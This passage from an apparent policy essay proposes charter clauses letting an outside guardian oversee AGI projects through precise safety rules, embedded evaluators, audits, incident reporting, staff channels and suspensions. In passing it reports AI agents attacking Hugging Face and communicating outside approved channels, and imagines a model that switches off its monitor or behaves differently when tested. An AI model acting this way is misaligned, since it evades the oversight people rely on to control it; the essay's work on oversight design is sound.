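|---|---|---|
| Test models properly before using them | Nobody outside a listed test team runs a new model until an outside evaluator signs an approval | Access logs and the date of the signature |
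| Supervise AI agents | Monitoring software runs whenever the agents do | Gaps in the monitoring records |
| Report problems promptly | The project tells the guardian within 24 hours of any event on an agreed list | Times of the event and the notice |

Rules like these would have made a difference before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of its tests on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but advised that stopping the test "was not required." OpenAI has also acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning did not run on those tests. A rule that monitoring must always run would have made the tests a breach whatever the staff thought of the danger, whereas if OpenAI had promised only to be careful, it could argue that its staff had made a reasonable judgement.

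The founders should also stop the project from weakening the safety policy it has to follow. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and notes that the new policy mostly covers models that outsiders use, while the older one also covers internal use. If a charter only required a company to follow its safety policy, the company could replace a strict policy with a lax one. The founders can prevent this by attaching a dated copy of the policy to the charter and requiring the guardian's consent to any change that weakens it.

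Precise rules go out of date, and a project can evade them, for instance by putting 500 researchers on its "test team". The charter therefore also needs a general duty of safety. But an arbitrator would need time to decide whether the project had broken that duty, so only a breach of a precise rule should trigger a fast remedy such as an automatic suspension.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

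By 15 October Anthropic had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members have company hardware, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or some details of how Anthropic builds its models.

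Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can redact information in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Apollo's team will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR can set its own priorities, but only for one large training run.

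Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

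OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the programme. The assessors also get unreleased models, source code and training data, far more than outsiders usually see. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the pledge.

Much of the argument over evaluators has been about what they can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

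A guardian clause could avoid part of this argument by requiring two versions of each report. The guardian would receive the full version and promise to keep it secret, while the project could redact the public one. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delaying publication is sensible for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but the guardian should hear about the flaw immediately.

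Evaluators also need a right to return. OpenAI first offered the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack two days on site. They eventually had six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They wrote that their drafting and redactions reflected a concern that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator whose access came from the charter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

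Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But these examiners report to a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that big banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

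Test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). More evaluators would not solve that problem. Evaluators can more reliably establish whether the project ran a test, kept its monitors on and told the truth about the results. A guardian needs those same facts to prove that the project broke a precise rule.

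### Audits and the White House accord

Illinois passed the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

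The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any deviations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the state gets a copy on request. If so, officials might never read a report they hadn't requested.

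Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These penalties are trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion. The audit could still help a guardian with stronger remedies of its own.

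A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register that AI auditors would have to join before carrying out audits required by state law. The bill would also let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state and bar auditors from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it. Such a register would help a guardian choose an auditor, but it would not give the guardian any audit findings.

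The White House accord of September 2026 is much vaguer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord is voluntary and does not explain how the reviews should work.

| Arrangement | Who receives the findings | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, and the public after limited redactions | Anthropic's board can act; METR and the public can only apply pressure |
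| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI, and the public in a more limited form | OpenAI's board can act, and so can its safety committee if it sees the findings |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer, the public in redacted form, and state officials | The attorney general can seek penalties |
| California's register, as proposed | A state agency receives complaints about auditors | It would oversee auditors, not AI projects |
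| White House accord | Not specified | The accord gives nobody a power to enforce it |

A charter could have the evaluators report to someone with power. At Anthropic, METR could send its full reports to the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as to management. At OpenAI, all four assessors could report directly to the Foundation's safety committee.

### Notice within hours

Illinois developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California normally allows 15 days.

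But these deadlines start only when the developer realises something is wrong, and the OpenAI team that saw the agents' improvised message board in May 2026 did not understand what it meant.

The charter can instead list warning signs that staff must report even if they seem minor. The list might include an agent that contacts the internet from a sealed test, agents that communicate outside approved channels, and a monitor that stops working. Software could send many of these reports automatically. The guardian would get many false alarms and need enough staff to sort through them.

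Developers in Illinois must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Three months is a long time if AI is doing much of the research. A guardian could ask for a weekly list of the models in use, their users and the computing power each model gets.

### Protected channels for staff

Employees may notice a breach that never appears in a log. Large developers in Illinois must let staff report anonymously, give them monthly updates and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Staff can also call the attorney general's hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The hotline matters because an internal report may go to the people accused in it.

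A dispute at OpenAI shows why staff may be reluctant to speak to outsiders. In October 2026 the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

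A good clause would let any employee give the guardian any information about a suspected breach, despite any confidentiality agreement, and would forbid the project to try to identify who reported it. If the project dismissed someone soon after they made a report, it would have to prove that it had another reason. American law similarly protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against investors. Once they show that the report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

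### A guardian's own AI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The outside investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often overconfident, wrong or hard to understand (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)).

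As projects automate more of their work, their records will grow faster than people can read them. The charter should therefore let the guardian use the project's best internal model from the day the staff start using it, with enough computing power to search all the logs. The guardian should run the model on machines that the project's managers cannot alter or monitor.

The guardian could check whether the project's own model was overlooking or hiding breaches by adding invented ones to copies of the logs. If the model found 40 out of 50, the guardian would have a rough idea of how many real breaches it was missing, though a model that recognised the test could do better on it than in real cases. The guardian should also have a competitor's model read the same records, because that model is less likely to have the same loyalties, although it may be weaker.

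### Remedies that start at once

A suspension clause requires the project to stop the disputed work as soon as the guardian gives notice of a breach, and not to resume it until the dispute is decided. United States government contracting has a similar rule. If a losing bidder protests soon enough, the agency must normally suspend the contract while the Government Accountability Office reviews the protest, for up to 100 days. The agency can carry on if the need is urgent, but must explain why in writing.

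An AGI project would need much shorter deadlines. The guardian's notice could suspend one model for five days, after which an emergency arbitrator would have to extend or lift the suspension. Three arbitrators could then decide the case within 30 days. The suspension should cover only the disputed use, because a project told to stop all its work might refuse.

The charter can also put the burden of proof on the project. Suppose the project breaches the charter ten times, and the records prove the breach in three cases, are unclear in six and wrongly show compliance in one. The guardian wins three of the ten cases if it has to prove the breach, but nine if the project has to prove that it complied.

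If the project bears the burden of proof, it can lose even when it has done nothing wrong. Suppose it faces ten mistaken accusations, and the records clear it in six cases but are unclear in the other four. It would lose those four. That may be acceptable if losing means a few weeks' delay, but not if the guardian can then dismiss the board. The founders could shift the burden of proof only for suspensions, or only when the project has failed to keep the required records.

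Extra directors are a stronger remedy for a proven breach. Companies often give preferred shareholders, who receive dividends before other shareholders, the right to elect two directors if the company misses six quarterly dividends. A guardian could likewise hold a special share that carries no votes until an arbitrator finds a breach, and then lets the guardian appoint two directors for a year. They would see the board's papers and could question management, but could not control a seven-member board. After a second breach, the guardian could appoint a majority of the board.

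Some projects would defy the arbitrator, so the guardian must also be able to go to court. The charter can make an injunction easier to get by stating that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Delaware judges have often accepted such statements. The founders could also encrypt the project's models so that nobody could start a large run without a key held by the guardian. Engineers who controlled the machines might eventually get around the encryption, but they would have to break the charter deliberately and leave evidence.

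### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. The two companies also have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that evaluators have argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Nonprofits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own money, which protects their independence but limits how many people they can hire.

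A guardian should not have to ask the project for money each year. The founders could make the project pay a fixed share of its computing costs into an independent fund, so that the payments would grow with the project. For Anthropic, 0.1% of the $895 billion it has committed, mostly to computing, would be about $895 million over the life of the contracts. A guardian with that much money could hire engineers and run its own tests.

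The project's leaders should not choose the guardian, and the guardian should not choose all its own successors. A university, a group of evaluators and a public official could each appoint one member for a single six-year term, with one term ending every two years. The one-term limit would mean that members don't have to please anyone to be reappointed. Members should also agree not to work for the project or its competitors for two years after they leave.

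Only a court should be able to remove a member, and only for misconduct or incapacity. To prevent an override during a dispute, which may be possible at Anthropic, the founders could make any change to the guardian clause take effect only after a year and forbid changes while a dispute is pending. They could still correct a bad design, but not escape a particular ruling.

### Several guardians, several sources

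Extra guardians add little if they all read the same reports. Suppose one guardian reads the project's reports and has a 20% chance of noticing a breach, a second has evaluators inside and a 50% chance, and a third hears from employees and has a 30% chance. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7) = 72%.

If all three relied on the project's reports, the chance would stay at 20%. These numbers are invented. Real guardians would not be fully independent, because a project that deceived its evaluators would probably deceive its employees too.

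Different guardians may still depend on the same information. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so trustees, attorneys general and foreign governments could all rely on the judgement of one small nonprofit. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose. A charter should give at least one guardian a source of information that neither METR nor management controls, such as employees or electricity records.

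The guardians also need to tell one another what they find. A good combination might be an evaluator that can see the models, trustees who can replace directors, and an attorney general who can go to court. Any of the three could order a five-day suspension, but two would have to agree before appointing directors. This would make it easy to stop a dangerous project briefly and harder for one captured guardian to take it over. But each extra guardian can raise false alarms. If each of the three wrongly suspended the project once a year, it would lose 15 days of work.

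### An unapproved model, day by day

Suppose a listed Delaware PBC has a charter that requires an outside evaluator to approve each new model before staff use it. On day 0, its researchers start using an unapproved model to design the model's successor. In one version of this example, the charter lacks the clause described above, so only shareholders can enforce the rule. In the other, the founders have added the clause. The events and dates are invented, but the lawsuit takes about as long as the MPower case.

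| Day | Bare charter | With the guardian clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers start using the model, and nobody outside knows | The guardian's software finds the model in the access logs but finds no approval |
| 1 | An engineer complains to her manager | The guardian asks for the approval, and the engineer contacts it directly |
| 2 | The manager replies that research does not count as use | Management makes the same argument, but the charter defines use; the guardian orders a suspension and the work stops |
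| 7 | The research continues | An emergency arbitrator asks the company to prove that it had approval; it cannot, and the suspension continues |
| 20 | The model helps design its successor | Evaluators finish testing the model and find that it sometimes switches off a monitor |
| 37 | The company starts training the successor | Three arbitrators find a breach, and the guardian appoints two directors |
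| 60 | A newspaper reports the engineer's complaint, and a shareholder asks to see company records | The company fixes the monitor, and the evaluators test the model again |
| 150 | The shareholder receives board minutes that do not mention the model | Staff have been using the approved model for two months |
| 170 | The shareholder sues | The guardian and the new directors review the company's controls |
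| 520 | A judge dismisses the case under the safe harbour | The two extra directors have left the board |

If the model doubled the pace of research, the company would gain two extra days of progress before the suspension. Under the bare charter, it would gain 520 days and would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

The clause could still fail on day 0 if the researchers ran the model on machines missing from the logs. The guardian would then have to rely on the engineer. It could also fail on day 2 if management refused to stop. The guardian would then need a court order, which might take another week or two. The order would work only if the project cared about disobeying a judge, and a national programme might not.

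### When guardians cause harm

Anyone who can inspect an AGI project can leak its secrets. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies had discussed having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Both measures would make theft harder. But an employee might not speak honestly in front of a colleague, and evaluators who see only one company are less likely to notice that it is pulling ahead of the others. The charter could instead keep the models on the project's premises, record what evaluators copy, and make evaluators liable for leaks.

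Inspection can also improve security. In a three-week exercise that METR reported in March 2026, one of its staff attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Knowledge of such vulnerabilities would also be very useful to a thief, so evaluators need security as good as the project's.

A competitor might use the guardian to delay the project. A project with a four-month lead could lose a quarter of it during a 30-day suspension, perhaps to a less careful rival. The charter should bar anyone with a stake in a competitor from serving as a guardian. If arbitrators reject two of the guardian's automatic suspensions, the charter could also stop it from ordering any more for a year. A stricter penalty might make the guardian too cautious to act.

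The greater danger is a guardian that uses its powers to take control. Nobody elects the members of a private guardian, yet they could delay a technology that affects everyone and, if a project repeatedly breached its charter, choose most of its board. If elected officials appointed the members, the public would have some say, but a government could more easily use the guardian for its own ends.

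The founders can limit this danger by letting the guardian stop work but not direct it. The guardian could not decide who gets a model, use a model for its own purposes or keep a copy. Any directors it appointed would owe their duties to the charter and leave on a fixed date. But the guardian could still direct the project by withholding approval until it did what the guardian wanted. The guardian should therefore have to give written reasons for every refusal, and the project should be able to appeal to arbitrators the guardian did not choose.
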